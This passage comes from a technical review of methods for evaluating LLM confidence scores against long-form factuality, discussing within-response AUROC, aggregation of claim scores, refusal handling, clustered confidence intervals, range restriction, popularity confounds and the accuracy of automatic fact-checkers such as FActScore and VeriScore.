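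The comparison covered over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Pooled AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for atoms (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ in a paired test across models). Within a single response, the AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. At the bottom of that range, a user would find errors just as well by checking atoms at random.

Part of this may come from matching by position. If a model skips one DNA letter, every later letter shifts by one place, and most of them are marked wrong even though each is the right complement of some input letter. Token probabilities could reasonably stay high throughout. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible alignment and found that it affected some tasks, but they kept strict position matching for the main results because they considered it the more realistic test.

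The confidence scores in SALT's main results come from token probabilities or the model's stated confidence, and the tasks involve computing an answer or copying from the prompt rather than recalling facts. The range of 0.45 to 0.7 is therefore a poor estimate for a score like LUQ on biographies, but it is a good reason to measure the within-response AUROC before building a tool that marks individual sentences. Amit and colleagues use the pooled AUROC for lines as their main ranking measure. In the pooled comparisons, the sum of the token log-probabilities ranked best, and scores from token probabilities beat stated confidence for both atoms and lines.

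Larger units can be harder to rank. Bouchard and colleagues found that sentences had lower AUROCs than claims for every model on both datasets. For GPT-4o's biographies, the best AUROC was 0.73 for claims and 0.65 for sentences. Their sentences contained about five claims on average, and one false claim can make a whole sentence unsupported. Samples that agree with the other four claims may still give the sentence a fairly high score. Changing the unit also changes the base rate. The fact-check supported 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but 46% of the sentences.

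### From claim scores to a response score

Most methods for long answers score each claim or sentence and then average the scores. Bouchard and colleagues compared the plain average with a geometric mean, a rank-weighted average and the minimum. The geometric mean and the rank-weighted average beat the plain average in about a fifth of the combinations of model and score. The minimum was much worse, lowering Pearson's coefficient by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

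The minimum does badly because it depends only on the lowest-scoring claim, while the factuality score is the share of all claims that are true. If 24 claims have confidence 0.9 and one has 0.2, the average is 0.87 and the minimum is 0.20. If only the low-scoring claim is false, the response's factuality score is 0.96, which is much closer to the average. A longer response also has more chances to contain a low score. Bouchard and colleagues still consider the minimum useful in high-risk settings, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the average.

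Averaging can also turn a weak claim score into a strong response score. In a large hypothetical set of biographies with 25 claims each, the probability that a claim is true varies from one biography to the next, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Each claim's confidence score is that probability plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 0.15 and is unrelated to whether the claim is true.

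| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC within a response | 0.50 |
| Pearson across all claims | 0.23 |
| Pearson across responses | 0.85 |

Averaging 25 scores removes most of the noise and leaves the part that all claims in the biography share. LUQ's coefficient for Gemini 1.0 Pro also had a magnitude of 0.85. LUQ scores each sentence separately, so it may well do better than chance within a biography, but its response-level correlation is no evidence of that.

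### Is the best score the same for claims and responses?

Bouchard and colleagues tested the same scores at both levels. They used the 500 biography prompts from FActScore and 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, human nerves and mountains. For each of these four topics, they chose the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. The responses averaged 22 to 32 claims, depending on the model and dataset.

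Four of their scores show how far results at the two levels can differ:

- *Entailment* is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a sampled response supports the claim.
- *Closeness* uses a graph that links each claim to the responses that support it. A claim scores highly if it is only a few links away from everything else.
- *Question answering* turns the claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how rarely the answers contradict each other.
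- *Betweenness* uses the same kind of graph as closeness and measures how many of the shortest paths run through the claim.

The table gives the range over five models.

| Score | Biographies: claim AUROC | Biographies: response Pearson | Science and geography: claim AUROC | Science and geography: response Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
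| Closeness | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Question answering | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Betweenness | 0.67 to 0.72 | −0.34 to −0.03 | 0.65 to 0.68 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

On biographies, entailment and closeness are at or near the top at both levels, so testing at one level would have been enough to choose a good method for the other. On science and geography, results at one level were a poor guide to the other. For Llama 4, entailment had a claim-level AUROC of 0.67 but a response-level correlation of only 0.09. Question answering had a claim-level AUROC of 0.58, which is close to chance, but a response-level correlation of 0.48.

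Bouchard and colleagues suggest that noise in the claim scores may compound when averaged, but random noise tends to cancel in an average. Noise also would not explain why a score that is weak on claims outperforms the others on responses. The question-answering score may instead reflect how reliable the model is on the subject as a whole. Averaging would make that clearer even if the score rarely identifies the false claim.

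Betweenness is the clearest case of a score that works on claims but fails on responses, probably because of how it counts paths. When the samples agree on many claims, many equally short paths connect any two responses, and each shared claim lies on only a small fraction of them. When the samples agree on just a few claims, each lies on a large fraction. A shared claim still scores higher than an unshared one in the same biography, but a biography with more agreement can have a lower average score.

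### Refusals

A refusal contains no claims, so a claim-level test excludes it. At the response level, a researcher has to either leave it out or assign it a score. Zhang and colleagues' penalised scores can create a correlation by themselves, as the previous section showed, and they also change a model's averages.

| Model | Mean factuality | Penalised | Mean uncertainty | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
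| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 72.4% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 42.7% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 86.6% of the prompts, but both of its penalised averages imply about 89.6%, so at least one of the published figures seems wrong.

The penalised average is useful for comparing how much correct information the models deliver per question, but it is a poor guide to how often they mislead people, because "I don't know" scores no better than an entirely false biography. If a study leaves refusals out instead, each model ends up with a different test set, and a model that declines the questions it would have got wrong is left with easier ones. To compare models fairly, a study can compute the correlation on the questions that every model answered and report the refusal rates next to it.

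### Averages over whole models

Across the six models in the LUQ study, each model's mean uncertainty and mean factuality have a Pearson correlation of −0.97. The correlation is only −0.60 across individual biographies written by GPT-4. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the variation between individual biographies, and the models differ a great deal in accuracy. The model-level correlation could still be −0.97 if every answer from a given model had the same uncertainty score, but that score would be useless for choosing between the model's answers.

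Six points are also very little data. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval for the correlation from −0.77 to almost −1, and Spearman's coefficient is −0.83. The ranking errors are among the three least factual models. Gemini 1.0 Pro has higher mean uncertainty than Vicuna-33B (61.7% against 55.3%) but also slightly higher factuality (43.2% against 42.5%). Average uncertainty easily separates GPT-4 from Vicuna, but someone choosing between two similar models would still need to fact-check them.

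Averages over tasks or topics have the same limits. If a model is about equally accurate on every task, the order of the task averages is mostly due to chance. The rank correlation across tasks can then be low even if, within each task, the model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

### Claims from the same response are not independent

Scoring claims gives a study far more data points than scoring responses, but many of those points repeat the same information. For example, *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 for five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One response called him an Irish architect and invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards to match. All 11 of its claims were false, and most followed from the first mistake.

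One error can lead to others even when the facts are unrelated. In SALT's DNA task, each output letter depends on a single input letter, so an earlier mistake should not matter. Amit and colleagues edited the earlier part of a model's answer and had the model write a later letter again. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones made the later letter less likely to be correct. Correcting wrong letters made it more likely to be correct, but the effect was smaller.

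The way a study splits text into claims also adds overlap. The prompt that Bouchard and colleagues used includes a sample sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, split into the separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held this role on Apollo 11 in 1969. If the first claim were false, the other two would be false as well.

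IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) is meant to detect invented stories like the one about Byrne. The model answers short questions about each claim in a separate session, without seeing the biography. If its answers contradict that claim or earlier ones, IUQ lowers the claim's confidence score and applies part of the penalty to later claims.

Fan and colleagues measured the correlation between confidence and true-or-false labels for claims about 50 people from FActScore, using five GPT-4o responses per person. After leaving out refusals, they had 235 responses and 4,759 claims. Pearson's correlation was 0.378 for IUQ (95% interval 0.353 to 0.402) and 0.377 for Closeness (95% interval 0.353 to 0.401).

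IUQ computes its intervals with Fisher's transformation. Setting n to 4,759, the number of claims, gives a standard error of 0.0145 and reproduces the published interval exactly. The calculation therefore treats every claim as independent, although about 95 claims concern each person. The interval is too narrow if it is meant to show how the score would perform on other people.

A bootstrap over questions avoids assuming that claims about the same person are independent. Each draw takes 50 people, with replacement, and includes every claim from all their responses, twice if a person is drawn twice. The other steps are the same as in the previous section. Drawing whole responses instead would not be enough, because the five responses about one person tend to share errors.

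Suppose the correlation within each person's claims is 0.68 for 25 people and 0.08 for the other 25. For simplicity, assume that everyone has the same number of claims, the same share of true claims, and the same mean and spread of confidence. The overall correlation is then the average, 0.38. Resampling claims keeps the mix of people almost fixed, so the interval extends only about 0.02 each way. Resampling people changes the mix from one draw to the next. The standard deviation between people is 0.30, so the standard error is 0.30/√50, or 0.042, and the interval extends about 0.08 each way, from 0.30 to 0.46.

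Without the raw data, one can estimate the widening from a standard formula for clustered samples:

effective number of claims = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

N is the number of claims and m is the number per person. The intraclass correlation, c, measures how similarly two claims about the same person affect the coefficient. For IUQ's result on GPT-4o, N is 4,759 and m is about 95.

| Intraclass correlation c | Effective number of claims | 95% interval for r = 0.378 |
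|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,759 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 830 | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 460 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 240 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.11 to 0.59 |

Even a c of 0.05 more than doubles the width of the interval. Fan and colleagues don't report c, and it would differ between models and confidence scores.

Collecting more claims about the same people soon adds little. If c is 0.10, the effective number of claims for 50 people cannot exceed 500, however many responses the study collects. One response each from 100 people would give about 2,000 claims and an effective number of about 690, with less than half the fact-checking of the original design. This estimate assumes that c stays at 0.10, but c may be higher within a single response than across five.

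IUQ's lead over closeness also needs to be tested with a paired bootstrap that resamples people. The two are level on GPT-4o. On Mistral Small, IUQ's correlation is 0.703 against 0.543 for closeness, and a gap that large would probably remain. Fan and colleagues also chose 50 prompts from LongFact, a set that covers mostly well-known topics. IUQ leads there by 0.04 to 0.08 depending on the model, but the published intervals are too narrow to show whether that lead would hold for other topics. IUQ is ahead on all six models, but they answered the same 50 prompts, so this is weaker support than six separate tests would be.

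## How the mix of questions changes the correlation

A correlation coefficient describes how a confidence score performs on one set of questions. The same score can have a much higher or lower coefficient on another set, depending on how much the questions differ in difficulty and whether something else, such as topic popularity, raises or lowers both confidence and factuality.

### Range restriction

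Suppose confidence and factuality have a Pearson correlation of 0.80 across questions about a varied set of people. Confidence then accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in factuality, and the other 36% is scatter around the line. A researcher repeats the test on a narrower set of people, where the standard deviation of confidence is half as large. This divides the variance that confidence accounts for by four, from 64% to 16% of the original variance, and leaves the scatter at 36%. The correlation falls to √(16/52), or 0.55, although a given rise in confidence still goes with the same rise in factuality.

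Statisticians call this range restriction. The general formula is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation in the wider set, r′ is the correlation in the narrower one, and u is the narrower standard deviation divided by the wider one. It assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level of confidence. If u is 0.75, a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.71, and if u is 0.25, it falls to 0.32.

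The formula also works in reverse, with u above 1. A researcher who adds very easy and very hard questions can raise a coefficient from 0.55 to 0.80 without improving the confidence score. Rank statistics and AUROC tend to move in the same direction, because responses that differ widely are the easiest to rank. The formula itself applies only to Pearson's coefficient.

### Why is GPT-4's correlation so weak?

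In the LUQ study, GPT-4's correlations (Pearson −0.60, Spearman −0.45) may be weak because its biographies cover a narrow range of factuality and uncertainty. Refusals probably narrowed the range further. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered every question about people of medium or higher frequency in the data but refused about 25% of the questions about "rare" people and 30% of those about "very rare" ones.

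Range restriction could explain the whole gap between GPT-4's correlation and Gemini 1.0 Pro's (−0.85) if the standard deviation of GPT-4's uncertainty scores were about 47% of Gemini's. To explain the gap with GPT-3.5's correlation (−0.71), it would have to be 75% of GPT-3.5's. Both seem possible, but the published results tables give means without standard deviations. The range restriction formula is only a rough guide here, because factuality scores cannot exceed 1.0 and their scatter probably shrinks near that limit.

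The rival explanation is that LUQ works less well on better models. A strong model may repeat its remaining errors in every sample, and LUQ would miss them. Zhang and colleagues found that correlations weakened at low temperature, which makes samples more alike, in the three other models they tested. They also describe LUQ as better suited to less factual models. The correlation mostly weakens as factuality rises across the six models, but both explanations predict this.

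More data could separate them:

| Data | If GPT-4 only has a narrower range | If LUQ works less well on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of uncertainty | About half of Gemini's | Similar to Gemini's |
| Factuality plotted against uncertainty | Same slope and scatter as for Gemini | Flatter slope or more scatter |
| Gemini biographies chosen to match GPT-4's spread of uncertainty | Correlation falls to about −0.60 | Correlation stays clearly stronger than −0.60 |
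| GPT-4 biographies of more obscure people, until the spread matches Gemini's | Correlation approaches −0.85 | Correlation stays weaker than −0.85 |

If both explanations are partly right, the results will fall in between. GPT-4 is now out of date, but the same doubt applies to the weaker correlations that Bouchard and colleagues found on newer models.

Confidence scores can be more informative in better models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual probability of being correct for five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.48 for the other models. The 0.94 is not comparable with a correlation across single responses, because the actual probability has to be an average over many answers. It also applies to stated confidence, not to agreement between samples.

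### Six models with little variation in stated confidence

Some models give almost the same confidence every time. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, one each from a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Random matching would get a third right on average. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and three of the models assigned it to an adult in over 80% of trials.

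The accuracy figures below come from the basic version of the task, and the other columns combine that version with three others that used reworded prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
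| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek V4's near-zero correlation is weak evidence about its reliability. DeepSeek was right only 23% of the time, but a model that always gave a confidence of about 88 and was right 88% of the time would also have a correlation near zero.

A nearly constant score can still correlate strongly with correctness, contrary to Lee's argument, because Pearson's coefficient ignores scale. A model that gave 93 for every correct match and 83 for every wrong one would have a correlation of 1, with a standard deviation of at most 5. In practice, though, models often round their scores. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found a tendency to round to the nearest 5%, and if DeepSeek does the same, most of its answers probably fall on two or three values. A narrow range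 is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's near-zero correlation, since its confidence varied more than any other model's.

Three texts are also a very narrow mix of questions. If a model is most confident about the text it usually gets wrong, its correlation will be negative, and a different three texts could reverse the sign. The study is a good illustration of how little stated confidence can vary, but this narrow mix makes it a poor basis for ranking the six models' confidence scores.

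### Popularity and length

Models tend to know more about people who appear often in their training data. Zhang and colleagues sorted the people in their test into five groups, from "very rare" to "very frequent", based on Wikipedia page views and co-occurrence in training data. Models generally wrote more factual biographies of the more frequent people, with lower uncertainty. GPT-4's scores varied little between groups, possibly because it refused many of the hardest questions.

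Popularity can produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose half the biographies in a test are about famous people, with a mean of 0.8 for both confidence and factuality, and half are about obscure people, with a mean of 0.4 for both. Within each half, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over all the biographies, the correlation is 0.80. The score has only separated famous people from obscure ones, and page views could do that for free. (Pooling claims from different responses can have the same effect, as the previous section showed.)

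Differences in difficulty between datasets can also create a correlation. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared several confidence scores on five Qwen2.5 models and six question sets. Two of the scores were the model's stated confidence and the output of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Across all models and question sets combined, these two scores had a correlation of only 0.09. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each score separately for every model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty, since recalibration pulls both scores towards the model's accuracy on each question set.

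Popularity can raise a model's confidence even when its answer is false. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested six models released before 2025 on short questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong performer of a song, its confidence rose with this count, with a Spearman correlation of 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of the song and of the performer. The other five models had correlations of 0.14 to 0.46 on the same task. The effect almost disappeared for basketball players, who rarely appear in the same article as their birthplace.

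Among correct answers about songs, the correlation between popularity and GPT-3.5's confidence was only 0.18, another case of range restriction. Ni and colleagues explain that correct answers mostly have high popularity and high confidence, which leaves little variation to measure.

The effect of a topic's popularity on factuality varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the precision of three models' knowledge about 600 entities, divided into low, middle and high popularity. Precision rose with popularity for DeepSeek V3.2, from 0.37 to 0.43 to 0.48, but fell for GPT-5.4, from 0.69 to 0.64 to 0.62. GPT-5.4 recalled a larger share of the facts about the most popular entities, so it may have been less selective about them. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of popularity for each model instead of assuming its direction.

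Length also affects how factual a response actually is. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 topics other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- *Earlier errors spread.* They put errors into the first sentence and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).
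- *Longer context makes accuracy harder to maintain.* They varied the length of an opening section on a different topic. The accuracy of the next section hardly changed.
- *The model runs out of facts it knows well.* They compared 400 words on either early life or career with 200 words on each. The single-topic texts were less accurate (86.0% against 88.3%).

They conclude that the third cause is the main one.

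The extra details in a long answer are also less likely to appear in other samples, which lowers an agreement score. If a test mixes short and long answers, part of the correlation can therefore come from length. In a study like LUQ, which uses the same prompt for every biography, length probably matters less than popularity, since making the biography five times as long lowered factuality by only four points. Length can also cause errors in the factuality labels, which is a separate problem.

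### Checking for these effects

The simplest check is to report the coefficient separately for rare and popular topics, and for short and long responses. If popularity alone produces the correlation, the coefficient within each group should be close to zero.

A smaller drop is harder to interpret because grouping narrows the range of confidence scores. If the standard deviation of confidence within a group is half its overall value, a correlation of 0.80 can fall to 0.55 even when popularity adds no information about factuality beyond the confidence score. A study should therefore report each group's standard deviations and the slope of factuality against confidence. Each group also has fewer biographies than the full set, which makes its correlation less precise. With 100 biographies in a group, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.67.

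The next check is a partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains after accounting for a third variable. With x for confidence, y for factuality and z for popularity, the formula is

r(xy given z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

If popularity is the only link between confidence and factuality and the relationships are linear, r_xy equals r_xz·r_yz and the partial correlation is zero. For example, if popularity has a correlation of 0.70 with confidence and 0.60 with factuality, popularity alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between confidence and factuality. If the observed correlation is 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.18/0.57, or 0.32. The same formula works with Spearman coefficients.

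Controlling for an imperfect measure of popularity removes only part of popularity's effect on the correlation between confidence and factuality. Page views, for instance, only approximate how often a person appears in the training data. Suppose measured popularity correlates at 0.80 with true popularity, and its correlations with confidence and factuality shrink in proportion, from 0.70 to 0.56 and from 0.60 to 0.48. If popularity is the only link between confidence and factuality, their partial correlation should be zero after controlling for true popularity, but it is 0.21 after controlling for measured popularity.

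If a model writes a shorter biography because it is unsure of the facts, controlling for length removes part of the signal that the researcher wants to measure.

When several models answer the same questions, their average factuality on each question is another useful control, since it reflects other sources of difficulty as well as popularity. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that semantic entropy and the instability of a model's answers correlate with a problem's error rate across a population of models. A confidence score can therefore predict errors partly because the question is hard for most models. A researcher with data like LUQ's could also correlate one model's confidence with another model's factuality. If that correlation is as strong as the one with the first model's own factuality, the score probably reflects the question more than the model's knowledge.

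The last check compares the confidence score with a baseline that uses only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and no access to the model under test. A classifier trained on the encoder's output predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Such a baseline can benefit from a question's subject area or format. For instance, a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by guessing.

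On ParaRel, a dataset of short factual questions, Seo and colleagues then tested the predictors on subject areas that did not appear in training.

| Predictor of LLaMA-3-8B's correctness | AUROC, familiar subjects | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities, with one-word answers | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe beat the baseline by 0.06 on familiar subjects and by 0.13 on new ones, so it used some information from the model. Token probabilities did best on new subjects, which suggests that they depended less on cues from the question. But on a dataset with longer answers, the probe's lead over the baseline was smaller on new subjects (0.07) than on familiar ones (0.15).

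Ghosh and colleagues compared probes that read the model's internal state just before it began to answer with an even simpler baseline, a bag-of-words classifier that uses which words appear in the prompt but not their order. On factual questions, the probe did not beat the baseline in 9 of 11 settings at the first layer where the probe became informative. Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the baseline in all 11 settings, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, although choosing the best of 21 depths after seeing the results favours the probe. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the probe beat the baseline in all four settings even at its first informative layer.

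Ghosh and colleagues trained these probes to predict self-consistency. They sampled ten answers to each question, and the probes predicted whether those answers would vary more than the median for that setting. The result shows that the wording of a question can predict disagreement between samples, which is the signal that LUQ and similar scores rely on. It does not show how well the wording predicts factual errors.

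To test a confidence score like LUQ, a researcher can predict factuality from the question alone, then add the score and measure how much the predictions improve on new questions. That improvement is more informative than the raw correlation if the aim is to show that the score reflects the model's knowledge.

### When a score based on popularity is still useful

An editor who has to decide which answers to check may not care why a score works. If people rarely mentioned in the training data get worse biographies, it makes sense to check those biographies first. Ni and colleagues deliberately added a measure of popularity, their article count, to token probabilities, which raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.84 to 0.88. The count alone correctly classified 79% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 77% for token probabilities.

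A correlation that comes mainly from differences in popularity is weak evidence that a model can detect its own errors. A confidence score that mostly tracks how well known a person is could rank a mixed set of biographies well but be of little use on a website that covers only obscure people. So even if the score is used only to choose what to check, the test questions need to vary in popularity about as much as the questions the system will receive in use.

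## How automatic fact-checkers label claims, and how often they are wrong

Most of the factuality scores in these studies come from automatic fact-checkers. A correlation between confidence and these scores therefore measures how confidence relates to the checker's labels, some of which are wrong.

In 2023, FActScore established the approach of checking a response claim by claim. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore followed in 2024, and researchers have since built faster versions. The tools differ mainly in which claims they check and where they search for evidence.

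### The pipeline, step by step

An automatic fact-checker first uses a language model to extract the claims from a response. The model can miss a claim, list the same one twice, or list something that isn't a claim. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and five retrained versions of it. From one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and labelled them supported. From another biography, it twice counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. Two extraction runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

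Each claim then has to make sense without the text around it. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing the film's identity. FActScore has no separate step for this. SAFE rewrites each claim to make such references specific, while VeriScore gives its extraction model the full response as context.

Rewording can also change the meaning. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) quotes a response saying that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and rejected it.

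The next step is to decide which claims to check. FActScore checks all of them. VeriScore checks only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm, and leaves out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences. Verifiable claims can be hard to separate from the rest. For example, VeriFastScore, a faster version built by Rajendhran and colleagues, rejected the claim that over-the-top physical comedy is a hallmark of animation, which is closer to a critic's judgement than a fact.

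A claim can also be true and checkable but irrelevant to the prompt. In Amatya and colleagues' study, a model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It responded that it had no information on him and described what garden designers do. Because nearly all of these claims were true, the response scored 0.93 on a training reward based on the share of supported claims.

SAFE filters out irrelevant claims, but VeriScore does not. When Amatya and colleagues added a filter, the share of supported claims from the models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. The true drops are probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

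The checker then retrieves evidence. FActScore uses a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects many true claims. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, so FActScore rejected the claim. SAFE and VeriScore search the web, which covers more facts but returns short snippets with little context. The results may also concern someone else with the same name or come from unreliable sites.

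Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web results and against the subject's Wikipedia article, with the same model judging both times. For the original Llama model, the average factuality score was 0.35 with web evidence and 0.14 with Wikipedia, and the two verdicts matched on 73% of that model's claims. Changing the source also changed the ranking of the six models.

A language model labels the claim by comparing it with the evidence. If the search finds nothing useful, a true claim gets the same "not supported" label as a false one.

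The model can also label a claim wrongly even when it has good evidence. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verdict models on claims paired with documents. The models tended to accept unsupported claims that copied the document's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the document. Some verdict models must also read a long document in pieces, and a claim that combines facts from distant parts may not be fully supported by any one piece.

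Finally, the checker turns its verdicts into a score. FActScore uses the share of claims that are supported, sometimes with a penalty for short responses. VeriScore combines that share, P, with a measure of how much correct information the response contains:

R = min(1, S/K) and F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims in a response, and K is the median number of claims per response in the study. If K is 20, a response with 10 claims, all supported, has an F1 of 0.67. A response with 20 claims, four of them unsupported, scores higher, at 0.80. K depends on which models are in the study. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same Llama biographies with K set to 5 and then to 29, the average F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.33. P, the share of a response's claims that are supported, is better for testing a confidence score because F1 also rewards length.

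Studies also need a rule for responses with no checkable claims. One of the retrained models often gave one-word answers. Its average P on general instructions was 0.10 when such responses counted as zero and 0.78 when Amatya and colleagues excluded them.

| Fact-checker | Claims it checks | Evidence | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | All | One Wikipedia page | 40 seconds |
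| SAFE (2024) | Relevant to the prompt | Five Google searches per claim | 29 minutes |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable | One Google search per claim | 104 seconds |
| BAFE (2025) | All | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page doesn't support the claim | 7 minutes |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | Verifiable | One Google search per sentence | 23 seconds |

The times for FActScore, SAFE and BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) come from a study by Zhao and colleagues, who developed BAFE. The times for VeriScore and VeriFastScore come from Rajendhran and colleagues, so the comparison is only rough. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical 14-sentence response. VeriFastScore extracts and labels all the claims in one call to a model trained on VeriScore's output.

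### An accurate average can hide wrong labels

Researchers commonly validate a fact-checker by comparing its average score with the human average, comparing its verdicts with human labels on individual claims, or correlating its scores with human scores across responses. These three methods can give very different results, as five invented responses with ten claims each show.

| Response | True claims | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Human score | Checker's score |
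|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 35 | 8 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The checker's average is exactly right, and its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the human scores, but it mislabeled 16 of the 50 claims. It rejected eight true claims and accepted eight false ones, so the errors cancel in the average.

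Zhang and colleagues chose FActScore partly for its reported error rate below 2%. Min and colleagues define this rate as the difference between the average score the automatic checker gives a model's biographies and the average score humans give them. The difference would be zero in the example above, even though a third of the labels are wrong. An error rate below 2% therefore supports using FActScore to compare models' average accuracy, but it does not mean that 98% of the individual labels are correct.

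Zhang and colleagues compared FActScore's scores for whole responses with human scores and found a correlation of 0.88 on 50 passages. This is good evidence that FActScore ranks responses much as people do, although with so few passages the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.93. The correlation would be unchanged if the checker rejected a fifth of the claims it now accepts in every response, which would lower a score of 0.90 to 0.72 and one of 0.50 to 0.40. It also depends on how widely the 50 passages vary in factuality. This correlation can justify using FActScore for a response-level test like LUQ's, but a claim-level AUROC needs evidence that the individual labels are right.

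VeriFastScore's scores correlate highly with VeriScore's, even though the two tools often label the same claim differently. The correlation was 0.80 across responses and 0.94 across the averages of 12 models. VeriFastScore gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% the opposite label, and it missed another 15%. Among the claims that both tools found, about one in five had conflicting labels. The comparison treats VeriScore's output as correct, so it can't show how often either tool is right.

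### How often the verdicts match human labels

Zhao and colleagues compared three checkers with human labels on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators, who could search the internet, judged each claim independently, and the majority decided its label.

| Fact-checker | Agreement with the majority | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 |

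FActScore's labels differed from people's on three claims in ten, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to its reliance on one Wikipedia page. This is compatible with the error rate below 2%, because that figure is about averages and Min and colleagues' annotators also had to judge claims against Wikipedia alone. When FActScore rejects a true claim that Wikipedia omits, Min and colleagues count the rejection as correct, while Zhao and colleagues count it as an error.

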